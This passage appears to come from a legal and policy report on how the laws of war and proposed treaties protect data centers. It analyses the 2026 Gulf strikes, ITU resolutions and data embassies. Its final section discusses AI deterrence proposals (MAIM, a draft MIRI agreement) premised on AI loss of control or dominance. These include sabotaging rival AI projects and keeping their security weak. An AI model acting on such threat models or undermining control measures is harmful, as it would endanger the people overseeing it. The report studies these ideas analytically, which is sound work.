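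Article 51's protection of data centers has a serious weakness, because an attacker need not count harm that it could not reasonably foresee. Operators keep their customer lists secret, which hides military workloads but can also hide the most vulnerable civilian ones, so an attacker may not know that a building serves a hospital.

States also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is, an attacker must count the deletion of civilian files as damage; otherwise, only damage to the servers and any physical consequences of losing the files count. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) found that only 11 states had taken up the question. Seven treated data as an object, two (Israel and Denmark) did not, and two wanted further study. The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data outside the law would create a serious gap. If data is not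 an object, the customer data that AWS could not restore would not count toward the harm from the Gulf strikes unless its loss hurt people or damaged property.

States disagree more sharply about cyber operations, which might wipe a data center's servers without damaging them. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had discussed the meaning of "attack". Six seemed to require physical harm, 12 took a broader view that can include a loss of function, and six had not settled the matter. If a state requires physical harm and does not regard data as an object, Articles 51 and 52 would hardly restrict it from wiping the servers. The state would still owe civilians the general duty of "constant care" in Article 57.

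### What the attacker and the defender must do

Under Article 57, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. It must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, give an effective warning if circumstances allow, and cancel the attack if the expected harm becomes excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least. For a data center, these rules might mean cutting off the military's access with a cyber operation instead of bombing the building, or hitting only the part that holds the military's servers. ICT4Peace emphasizes that an army must find out what a site is used for before striking it.

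Article 58 requires the defending government, as far as feasible, to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks, which includes keeping military objectives away from them. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this with data centers. Armed forces can avoid shared sites completely, as South Korea did by building its own Defense Integrated Data Center. They can rent from a commercial provider but keep military work in physically separate facilities, such as the portable data centers Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If they must share, they can at least avoid sites that hold health or banking data.

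The word "feasible" gives governments considerable discretion. Israel argues that large technology companies offer processors and storage it could not otherwise obtain, so it can say that complete separation is impractical. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and conclude that states must separate the two kinds of site. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out that the risks to civilians may depend on peacetime decisions about siting and protection. A government that waits until war to move its software may have nowhere to put it. Under Article 51(8), a defender's violation does not release the attacker from its own duties to civilians.

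### Servers in neutral states

A belligerent's software may run in a country that is not at war. In one reported case, an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until the company cut off the unit's access in 2025. The servers might have met both conditions in Article 52, but an enemy of Israel that bombed them would have been attacking a NATO member.

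Article 52 limits what an army may attack, but it does not settle whether the army may strike a data center in a neutral country. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war makes neutral territory inviolable. It also allows a neutral state to let belligerents use its telegraph and telephone cables, provided it treats both sides alike. A data center resembles a telephone exchange when it relays messages, but it looks more like a military facility when an army uses it to analyze intelligence or select targets. A belligerent might claim a right to act if the neutral government failed to stop such use. The government could reply that it had no way of seeing what a foreign army was running on a private company's servers.

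Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombing non-American targets there, so the laws of war applied to the data center strikes. Whether Iran was entitled to go to war with either country is a separate question under the UN Charter.

### An invented example

Suppose a country at war has a data center with 10,000 servers in one building. Two hundred of them run software that selects targets for its missiles, and the rest serve hospitals and banks. The army has a second site that can take over the targeting software within an hour. Two of the hospitals have no backup. The enemy knows all this from reliable intelligence and is considering a missile strike.

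The site meets the first condition because the targeting software contributes directly to military action, and the 2% figure does not change that. Lawyers would disagree about the second condition. Alcala and Nasu could argue that the second site removes any definite advantage, so the attack is unlawful. UNIDIR would disregard the second site. Klonowska and Schmitt would consider interrupting missile targeting for an hour a definite advantage, but probably a small one unless the enemy has planned an operation for that hour.

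If the site qualifies, how much of it the enemy may hit depends partly on where the military work runs. If the 200 servers stand in their own wing, Schmitt would limit the target to that wing, provided the enemy can hit it precisely. The majority would call the whole building a military objective, but Article 57 would still require the enemy to choose the wing if that was feasible and served the same purpose. If the software moves among servers throughout the building, a missile can't hit the military work without also hitting the civilian work. The enemy must then consider a cyber operation or another military target of similar value.

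Finally, the enemy must weigh the expected civilian harm, and the result depends heavily on which harm it counts:

| Expected harm | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians killed in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who foreseeably die when hospital systems fail | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers destroyed in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Bank and hospital records erased | Does not count in itself | Counts |
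| Bank systems out of action, with no physical harm | Does not count | Unsettled |
| Customers inconvenienced | Does not count | Does not count |

If the second site were working, the strike would interrupt the missile campaign for an hour and kill the technicians and perhaps some patients in the two hospitals. That harm is probably excessive on either reading. If the second site were not working, the strike could stop the missile campaign for weeks. A lawyer using the narrow reading might then approve it, if the hospitals could keep their patients alive by working on paper. A lawyer using the broad reading would also count the loss of 9,800 servers and a large volume of records as harm, and could reasonably reject the strike. The defending government may also bear some responsibility, since it put missile targeting in the same building as hospital systems when it had another site available.

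### The March 2026 strikes

Iran's best argument starts from Amazon's known relationship with the Pentagon. Amazon is one of four companies with a contract for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the US military's main cloud program. The US military already runs some of its AI on AWS, and armies like to run AI close to the fighting because delays in sending data can matter in fast operations. If American or allied forces were using the Gulf sites this way, Klonowska and Schmitt think both conditions would be met. On the American and Israeli view, Iran would then not have had to count the civilian servers in the same buildings.

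None of this shows what was running in those buildings on March 1. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore doubt that the Gulf sites held the Pentagon's most sensitive work, though they consider some AI processing more likely than storage, and other armed forces may have been customers. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites ran American or Israeli military workloads, and interprets the attack mostly as a message to supporters of the US military, which does not count as a military advantage.

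Iran said it attacked the data centers to find out what they did for enemy forces. This also counts against it, because Article 57 and its customary equivalent require an attacker to investigate that before attacking. If Iran didn't know, it should have presumed that the data centers were civilian.

Moffet and Travers call the attacks "likely war crimes". Their stronger argument is that no public information indicates that the sites had a military use or purpose. They also argue that the attacks might have been indiscriminate even if military software was present, because explosives cannot be confined to particular servers. That argument conflicts with the majority view that the whole building becomes the target. Klonowska and Schmitt, more cautiously, say the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or nearly certain future military use, but that there is too little public information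 for a definitive judgment.

On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful, mainly because Iran has given no sign that it verified its targets. Proof that the US military used the sites would weaken that conclusion, but it would not show that Iran had adequate grounds when it attacked. The public evidence also doesn't show what intelligence Iran had, whether any military work ran on separate equipment, whether the outages injured anyone, or whether Iran considered a narrower attack. It is unclear whether the data center in Bahrain was the intended target. If the drone was aimed at something else nearby, the damage to Amazon's building was incidental, and the strike's legality depends on that other target.

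The same questions apply to reported American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran. According to SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Beirut, civil society groups reported that the strikes hit at least two, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. Georgia Tech identifies one site in Tehran as a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah. A link to the IRGC would help the attackers' case if the building was supporting military operations. State ownership of a bank would not justify a strike unless one accepts the American view that war-sustaining objects are lawful targets and can show that the bank was paying for the war.

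### What a new agreement could settle

*The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) argues that data centers still lack adequate legal protection. They have the same protection as any other civilian object, but they can lose it through a small military use unknown to their other customers. Dams and nuclear power stations, by contrast, have special protection under Article 56 that can continue even when they become military objectives.

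A new agreement could set a threshold for shared sites, for example by protecting a building unless the military uses a substantial part of it. This would be hard to negotiate, because it would reverse the rule that any effective contribution is enough, and an army could shield its most valuable software by keeping its use of a building below the threshold. A more modest agreement could leave the definition alone and require attackers to count civilian servers, essential data and the loss of important services as harm. The United States and Israel would have to give up their current view on civilian servers, but they could still attack a site of real military importance.

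The agreement could also replace the defender's duty to do what is "feasible" with a specific duty. States might list the data centers that serve hospitals, banks and utilities, and promise to keep military work out of them. An attacker would then know which services depended on a site and could not claim ignorance of the consequences. The list would offer little protection unless the other side believed it, which depends on whether technical checks can show what a site is used for.

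If a treaty only barred its parties from "attacking" listed sites, some of them could still claim a right to erase the data by cyber operation, so the text would have to mention deletion and loss of function. It would also have to say what happens when a belligerent uses servers in a neutral country. The host could promise to investigate a complaint and suspend the military customer, and the complaining state could promise not to strike during the investigation.

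## Proposals to protect data centers and other digital infrastructure

As of early December 2026, no government, UN body or research institute appears to have published treaty text specifically restricting military attacks on data centers. The closest proposal is a draft resolution that Ghana submitted in July to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It names data centers but would not be legally binding.

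Two other drafts, neither proposed by a government, deal with cyber operations. The security company SecPoint's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Cyber Warfare (TPCW)* (2026) would ban destructive cyber operations against civilian systems and critical infrastructure, including those that states carry out through proxies. The *Digital Ceasefire & De-escalation Handbook* (2026), a working draft from October, lists attacks on internet infrastructure among the digital operations that warring parties would prohibit.

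### The 2026 resolutions at the ITU

The Gulf states took their complaint about Iran to the ITU Council, which governs the agency between its conferences, held every four years. The UAE introduced a draft resolution on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council and Jordan, and the Council adopted it by consensus on May 1. *Historic UAE-led resolution targets attacks on telecom infrastructure* (Ata, 2026) reports that Iran's rival draft failed and that the ITU had never before formally denounced attacks of this kind. Its earlier resolutions on Ukraine and Palestine had concerned aid and rebuilding.

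ITU's *Resolution 1436* (2026) condemns Iran's "widespread unlawful targeting" of civilian objects in Bahrain, Kuwait, the UAE and Jordan. It mentions telecommunication services and submarine cables but not data centers. It also calls the attacks contrary to the ITU's constitution, but the articles it cites are a weak legal basis for that claim. Article 1 sets out the agency's general purposes, Article 38 requires members to establish the channels that international telecommunications need, and Article 45 requires them to avoid harmful radio interference. The drafters of Articles 38 and 45 were addressing engineering problems rather than military attacks. The resolution is therefore better evidence of political disapproval than of a legal rule. Its main practical effect is to make the ITU monitor the attacks and assess the damage.

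Iran's mission in Geneva (2026) responded that some of the claims lacked verifiable evidence, and denied that Iran had targeted civilian telecommunications. The denial is hard to reconcile with Iran's announcements that it had attacked Amazon, unless Iran regards the Amazon sites as military or as something other than telecommunications. By November, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, wanted the ITU to make a neutral assessment of the war damage to Iranian networks, according to the Iranian state channel Al-Alam.

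Ghana's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) sought to replace such complaints with a general principle. It asked the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, the agency's highest body, to adopt a resolution on civilian telecommunications and information and communication technology. The draft resolution lists data centers alongside submarine cables, satellites, internet exchange points and land networks. It would affirm that such civilian infrastructure is critical and "presumed to be a civilian object", and would express grave concern at deliberate attacks that disrupt essential services. Ghana's explanatory note mentions physical attacks, cyber attacks and sabotage.

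Ghana identified dual-use infrastructure, such as networks that an army uses to launch drones or conduct electronic warfare, as the central question and deliberately left it open. Its draft resolution would not create, change or interpret the conditions under which an object loses protection, and the ITU would take no position on the facts of any particular conflict. Ghana reasoned that this would allow states with different views on targeting to support the same text.

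The draft would therefore not have changed the legal position of any data center that armed forces hit in 2026. Most lawyers already accept the presumption of civilian status, and the draft would give shared sites no added protection. Its additions are administrative. The ITU's Secretary-General would report periodically on the damage that conflicts do to networks worldwide, and the agency would help members restore service. Governments would also be invited to designate civilian ICT infrastructure as critical in their national laws.

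The conference met in Doha and closed on November 27. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the final texts. Governments agreed to cooperate on the resilience of submarine, land and satellite networks. The ITU restricted access to the provisional texts, so it is not publicly clear whether they adopted Ghana's draft. Press TV's *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026) describes a resolution that Iran proposed in Doha, which Hashemi regards as a key to obtaining compensation. Compensation is a different aim from prevention, though a state that expected to pay might choose its targets more carefully.

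### The 1884 cable convention

States first agreed to protect undersea telegraph cables in the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, which they signed in Paris in March 1884. It covers cables outside territorial waters that land in a party's territory. Article 2 makes it a punishable offense to break or damage such a cable, deliberately or through culpable negligence. Article 10 lets a warship of one party check the papers of another party's merchant ship if the warship's officers suspect a violation. The US Navy used that power in 1959, when it boarded a Soviet trawler near several broken Atlantic cables.

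Article 15 removes war from the convention's scope by preserving "the liberty of action of belligerents". Britain, which dominated the cable business, declared when it signed that a belligerent party would be free to act as though the convention did not exist.

The United States, Britain and Germany all belonged to the convention, and they used that freedom in the next major wars without violating the treaty. In 1898 the United States cut cables off Cuba and the Philippines during its war with Spain. A British company that owned some of the Philippine cables later claimed compensation, but an Anglo-American arbitration tribunal rejected the claim in 1923. On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. German cruisers then attacked British cable stations in the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

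The convention was useful in peacetime, when shipowners and governments shared an interest in keeping cables intact. In wartime, cables became valuable targets because enemies relied on them, and data centers are now valuable targets for the same reason. An agreement with a wartime exception like Article 15 might discourage sabotage between states at peace, but it would not have applied to Iran, Russia or Ukraine in 2026.

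States later accepted one limit on cutting cables in war. Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids an army to seize or destroy submarine cables connecting occupied territory with a neutral country, except in cases of absolute necessity. When peace is made, the parties must restore the cables and settle compensation. The rule covers only a small share of cables, but it gives neutral users some protection. A similar rule for data centers could require an unusually strong military reason for attacking a site that neutral countries depend on, and compensation afterwards.

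Cables and their landing stations remain exposed to attack. According to Arseni (2026), Gulf countries told the ITU Council that strikes in late March had hit a landing station in the UAE, the building where an undersea cable reaches shore. The 1884 convention would not have protected that building even in peacetime, because it applies only at sea.

### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Modern proposals first addressed cyberattacks rather than bombing. In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" at the RSA security conference in San Francisco. Governments would promise not to target technology companies, private businesses or critical infrastructure with cyber operations. They would also report software vulnerabilities to manufacturers instead of stockpiling them, limit the development and spread of cyber weapons, and help companies respond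 to attacks. Smith also wanted an independent body, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

Smith's proposed Digital Geneva Convention was meant to protect civilians from state cyber attacks "in times of peace", so its name is misleading, because the Geneva Conventions protect people during wars. It would have protected Amazon's data centers as private property, but only from cyber operations and mainly before a war began.

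No government opened negotiations on Smith's treaty, but the idea led to voluntary commitments. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft but not Amazon or Google, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments launch cyber attacks on innocent people and businesses. The group has since grown to nearly 160 companies, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and has endorsed a digital emblem for marking protected systems. In November 2018, France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a legally non-binding political commitment open to governments, companies and civil society groups. One of its principles concerns attacks on critical infrastructure.

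Smith also argued that the industry should act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that defends customers everywhere and attacks none of them. The largest cloud companies find it harder to claim neutrality now that they sell computing to armed forces. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all hold contracts for the US military's main cloud program. If a treaty protected their data centers because the companies were neutral, an adversary would reasonably ask them to give up those contracts, or at least to run the military work outside the protected data centers.

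### Bilateral declarations and a treaty on critical infrastructure

In 2023 the German Council on Foreign Relations, a Berlin research institute, proposed that pairs of states sign declarations not to conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure. The two governments could choose the sites or sectors themselves, so they would not need a UN forum or a universal definition of critical infrastructure. India and Pakistan already have a comparable arrangement that bars physical attacks on nuclear facilities. The proposal does not appear to have led to any declarations.

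The United States and China had come close to such a commitment earlier. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, *The New York Times* reported that the two governments were negotiating a promise not to be the first to disable each other's critical infrastructure with cyber weapons in peacetime. Xi and Barack Obama instead announced a commitment on the theft of trade secrets. On infrastructure, they made no direct promise and only welcomed a UN experts' report that contained voluntary norms.

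*Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure* (Pawlak and Géry, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment published, proposes a global treaty but does not draft its articles. It distinguishes prohibitions on attack from positive duties, such as meeting security standards, sharing information and helping other states after an incident. Pawlak and Géry thought states were more likely to agree on the duties than on the prohibitions, because a much broader set of approaches to the duties already exists.

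That distinction also partly solves the problem of defining "critical infrastructure". For positive duties, each state could decide which of its own operators the treaty covers, and would have a reason not to designate too many because it would have to supervise them. Under the EU's 2016 cybersecurity directive, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, but Finland identified almost 11,000 and had to oversee them all.

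A prohibition must be precise enough for states to know what they may not attack. Pawlak and Géry consider either listing protected types of infrastructure or banning attacks that have certain effects. A list could imply that attacks on anything missing from it are allowed. A ban based on effects avoids that problem, but states would have to agree on which effects count. In their example, an attack that disrupts a wind farm's computers would be judged by its consequences for the people and businesses that need the electricity, rather than by the disruption itself.

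A treaty that listed data centers as a protected type of facility would protect a site that trains advertising models as much as one that runs hospital records. If the treaty instead banned attacks based on their effects, it would protect the hospital's site but might not protect the advertising one, and an attacker would need to know who each site's customers were. A ban on effects would therefore work better alongside a public list of the sites that support essential services.

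Pawlak and Géry also wanted states to report on their compliance, consult each other about disputes and perhaps submit them to a court or arbitrator. They acknowledged that the states most associated with hostile cyber operations would probably refuse any treaty with strong provisions for settling disputes. They suggested that the EU should lead, and that a proposed UN program of action on cyber security could address critical infrastructure first.

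States have not begun negotiating the treaty, and the EU does not appear to have taken on the role. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it covers crimes by individuals and cooperation between police forces, and does not restrict what armies do. Of the Carnegie proposal's elements, the choice of subject has come closest to being adopted, since the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security has made critical infrastructure a main theme.

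The proposal would do little about drones, because better cybersecurity cannot protect a roof or a substation from them. A duty to keep tested backups in another region, however, would have helped some of the customers who lost data in the Gulf. States could extend the proposal's method to physical attacks by prohibiting the same effects regardless of the weapon used. But that would mean rewriting the laws of war, and many of the governments that might accept a cybersecurity treaty would object.

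### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Governments already have a non-binding rule against some cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under norm 13(f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity, "contrary to its obligations under international law", that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use to provide public services. Under norms 13(g) and 13(h), states should also protect their own critical infrastructure and respond when another state requests help.

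The norm can cover data centers because each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain, for example, designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. But the norm applies only to ICT activity, meaning operations through computers and networks, so it does not cover missile or drone strikes, even those that severely disrupt public services.

The Ukrainian company Kyivstar has suffered both a cyberattack and a physical attack. In December 2023 Russian hackers wiped thousands of its virtual servers and cut off about 24 million mobile customers. In September 2026 Russia said it had struck a Kyivstar data center in Kyiv. Norm 13(f) can apply to the hacking but not to the strike.

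Hacking a data center would breach norm 13(f) only if it was already illegal. The experts wrote in their 2015 report that norms are not meant to restrict action that international law otherwise allows. The norm still applies in war, but the laws of war then determine most of what is legal. The norm therefore does not forbid a cyber attack on a data center used to select missile targets if those laws allow it, and adds only a weaker, voluntary prohibition if they don't. Pawlak and Géry conclude that norm 13(f) offers less protection than general international law, because it covers only unlawful acts that cause a particular kind of damage. They want any treaty with a similar rule to state that other prohibitions remain in force.

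In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2025), where governments meet Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations, adopted a resolution that deals more directly with wartime. It expresses a shared commitment to protect civilians from ICT activities during armed conflict, but notes that states hold different views on how the laws of war apply. Like the UN norm, the resolution is non-binding and does not cover missiles.

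The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) points out that cyber operations can let armies achieve their aims without physical damage, although in practice they often harm civilians and their data. If a treaty banned cyber operations against data centers but left missile strikes to existing law, an army with a lawful target might have to use the more destructive method. A treaty could avoid this by covering both, or by allowing cyber operations that affect only the military's part of a site.

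### The UN Global Mechanism

The voluntary norms now have a permanent forum. A temporary UN working group on ICT security finished in July 2025, and states agreed to replace it with a Global Mechanism that decides by consensus. In April 2026 UNIDIR suggested using the Mechanism to discuss with companies how to protect the dual-use infrastructure and data they run, but it did not propose a treaty. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are also developing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

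The Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York on July 20–24. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), several delegations, including the Pacific Islands Forum, Bangladesh, Ghana and Switzerland, raised the risk of disruption to data centers, submarine cables and satellites. They raised it in a debate on malicious ICT activity, which also covered ransomware, spyware and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, and were not negotiating a rule against bombing data centers.

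States also set up two working groups on critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead one on new threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other on the skills and institutions that countries need to protect themselves. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that all members should formally approve the groups' leaders instead of leaving the choice to the chair. This dispute over procedure suggests that some governments would carefully scrutinize a proposal to limit their armed forces.

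Delegations also disagreed about which outside organizations could attend, because some governments had objected to particular applicants. This dispute matters more for data centers than for government-owned bridges or power stations. The companies that operate data centers know where workloads run, how backups work and which sites could separate military customers from civilian ones, so diplomats who exclude them may write duties that nobody can carry out. But these companies also sell services to armed forces and would profit from a rule that protected their property without restricting those sales.

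The Mechanism could still help by producing agreed guidance that states should treat data centers serving hospitals and utilities as critical. It is poorly suited to negotiating a ban on physical attacks, since its mandate concerns ICTs and any participating state can block agreement. The ITU, like the Mechanism, was not created to decide which targets militaries may attack. The ITU says its Secretary-General is preparing a plan, under a statement from its 2025 development conference, to keep public networks running during wars and disasters.

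### Data embassies

A government can also protect its data by keeping a copy abroad. A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under a special legal status. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in June 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online and fears both cyber attack and invasion, so it keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data center.

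Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives Estonia's server rooms there protections similar to those of an embassy. Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the premises are exempt from search, requisition and seizure for debt. Estonia's data and equipment also have immunity. The two governments wrote a separate agreement because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was designed for diplomats and their buildings, and a rented server room does not clearly qualify as an embassy.

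Luxembourg makes all these promises, which prevent its police from taking a server and its courts from ordering someone to hand over the data. They do not bind Russia, which is not a party to the agreement. Protection for ordinary embassies is limited in the same way. The diplomatic convention mainly requires the host country to respect and protect an embassy, so when a strike widely attributed to Israel destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus in April 2024, those duties belonged to Syria. An attacking state must still obey the UN Charter and the laws of war, but a data embassy agreement adds nothing to those obligations.

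Luxembourg's location probably does more to protect Estonia's servers than their immunity does. An attack there would be an attack on a NATO member far from Russia's border, and Russia would gain little if Estonia kept other copies. A data embassy in a more exposed country would be less secure. Bahrain adopted a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data there under their own country's law. The law determines whose courts and authorities can access the data, which is valuable in peacetime, but it did not help any customer whose only copy was in Amazon's Bahrain region in 2026.

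Moving data abroad can still reduce the harm from an attack. Shortly before Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government bodies move their data to commercial clouds, and those bodies then copied important records to servers in other countries. This works well for registers and other files that are small enough to copy and usable as soon as they are opened. An AI company can also store copies of a trained model abroad, but it would be expensive to duplicate a campus whose accelerators cost tens of billions of dollars. A data embassy would therefore preserve a country's AI models but not the compute needed to train them or run them at scale.

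### Whether existing law is enough

Many governments doubt that a new agreement is necessary. According to Pawlak and Géry, the dominant position among Western governments is that existing international law already applies, and a cyber treaty would depart from that position. A similar objection to a treaty on data centers is that the law already protects civilian sites and the real problem is that states break it. The Gulf strikes support this view. On the public evidence, Iran violated rules that already bound it, and it might have ignored a treaty on data centers too.

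A new treaty could also weaken existing rules. If it protected only listed data centers, an army might treat every other site as a lawful target. Pawlak and Géry reply that general law would continue to protect whatever a narrow treaty left out. That is legally correct, especially if the treaty says so, but a commander who must decide quickly may give more weight to the list than to the disclaimer.

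The better answer to the objection is that existing law leaves shared data centers exposed even when everyone obeys it. More obedience would not help hospitals and banks whose servers share a building with military work, if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. A new agreement could help them, but only by changing what armies may do to dual-use sites or what they may run there. The main texts and proposals so far do neither:

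| Text or proposal | Acts it covers | What it leaves to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine cable convention, 1884 | Damage to cables at sea | Everything belligerents do in wartime |
| UN norm 13(f), 2015 | Cyber operations that are already unlawful | All physical attacks, and any cyber operation the laws of war allow |
| Digital Geneva Convention, 2017 | State cyber operations in peacetime | Wartime conduct and physical attacks |
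| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement, 2017 | Entry, search and seizure by the host state | Attacks by any other state |
| Critical infrastructure treaty, 2024 | Cyber operations, with prohibitions still to be defined | Physical attacks |
| Draft ITU resolution, 2026 | Deliberate attacks on civilian infrastructure | When a dual-use site loses protection |

These gaps exist partly because they help states agree. Britain could sign the cable convention because it stayed free to cut an enemy's cables, and Ghana expected states to support its draft because they could keep their own views on targeting. A text on data centers with a similar exception might well attract many signatures. It could improve reporting, repairs and backups, and give governments clearer language for condemning an attack on a purely civilian site.

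It would leave states free to carry out every attack that the law now allows, so it would not address the strongest argument for a new treaty. Some writers on AI deterrence would prefer that outcome because they want rivals' AI data centers to remain vulnerable.

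## Proposals that keep AI data centers open to attack

Some AI policy researchers think states should be able to threaten each other's AI data centers. They fear that one country will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) and then dominate the others or lose control of it. If rivals can credibly threaten to disable the data centers it would use, that country has a reason to hold back. A general ban on attacking data centers would weaken that reason.

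### How MAIM works

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, rather than waiting to retaliate.

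Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. They expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. A country only months ahead could then become impossible to catch.

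Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the AI, so they would want to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think the rivals could succeed, because advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that understood this would expect sabotage if it raced for superintelligence, and might decide not to race.

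States would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage because they need to know what a rival is building. They could then turn to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that MAIM treats physical attacks on data centers as a last resort. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of researchers and high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics, though he thinks states are much less likely to use the more extreme methods.

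### The limits MAIM places on attacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other which AI activities would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. They do not want governments to bomb data centers whenever a rival makes progress, and they want companies to build AI data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Inspections and other forms of transparency would help states distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services, so states would have less reason to attack those centers.

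Delaney infers that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose giving AI projects the strongest available cybersecurity, because a state that can stop a project by hacking it has less need to bomb it. Weaker security would expose those projects to criminals and spies too. A company that also stored hospital records in the same data center would have good reason to object.

Together, these limits partly restrict attacks. They favor sparing ordinary services, trying cyberattacks before missiles, and keeping likely targets away from cities. Some resemble precautions that the laws of war already require. But under MAIM, no state promises to spare a particular building, and each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

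It is also doubtful that existing law would allow the physical attacks. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many governments think this includes an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not obviously an actual or imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. They are proposing that states adopt this view, and they acknowledge that most have not yet done so. Even during a war, a site training a general-purpose model might not be a military objective, unless lawyers accepted Alcala and Nasu's view that exceptional computing power can be enough to make it one.

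MAIM therefore relies partly on threats that a state probably could not lawfully carry out in peacetime. A new treaty would still make these threats less believable to rivals, because the government making them would have specifically promised not to attack data centers.

### What the draft superintelligence agreement allows

MAIM does not require a treaty, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes one that includes the threat of attack. MIRI argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Its *Refining MAIM* quotes an earlier proposal that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside an agreement violated its limits. The draft agreement sets out a procedure for carrying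 out this idea.

The proposed agreement caps training at 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a hundredth of what a recent training run for a leading model used. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes to destroy AI hardware.

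Before attacking, a member must normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip these in an emergency. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. If an attack meets these conditions, other members agree not to retaliate or impose sanctions.

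The attacker does not need permission, but an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each attack. If the Council finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions against the attacker or require it to give up AI hardware. The threat of these penalties might deter a small country from making reckless accusations, but the review would not undo the damage to a data center. China also seems unlikely to support penalties against itself.

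The agreement also covers countries that never joined. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. Even then, the remaining members could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The promise not to retaliate would not bind a country outside the agreement, which could treat the strike as an ordinary act of war. Members would also remain bound by the UN Charter, which prevails over conflicting treaties, so their agreement could not give them a right to bomb a non-member if the Charter forbids it.

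The wording on civilian harm also has a gap, because it requires members to minimize harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I is stricter because it makes no exception for mission requirements. A real treaty would need to say that the laws of war still apply.

### Whether compliant sites are safe

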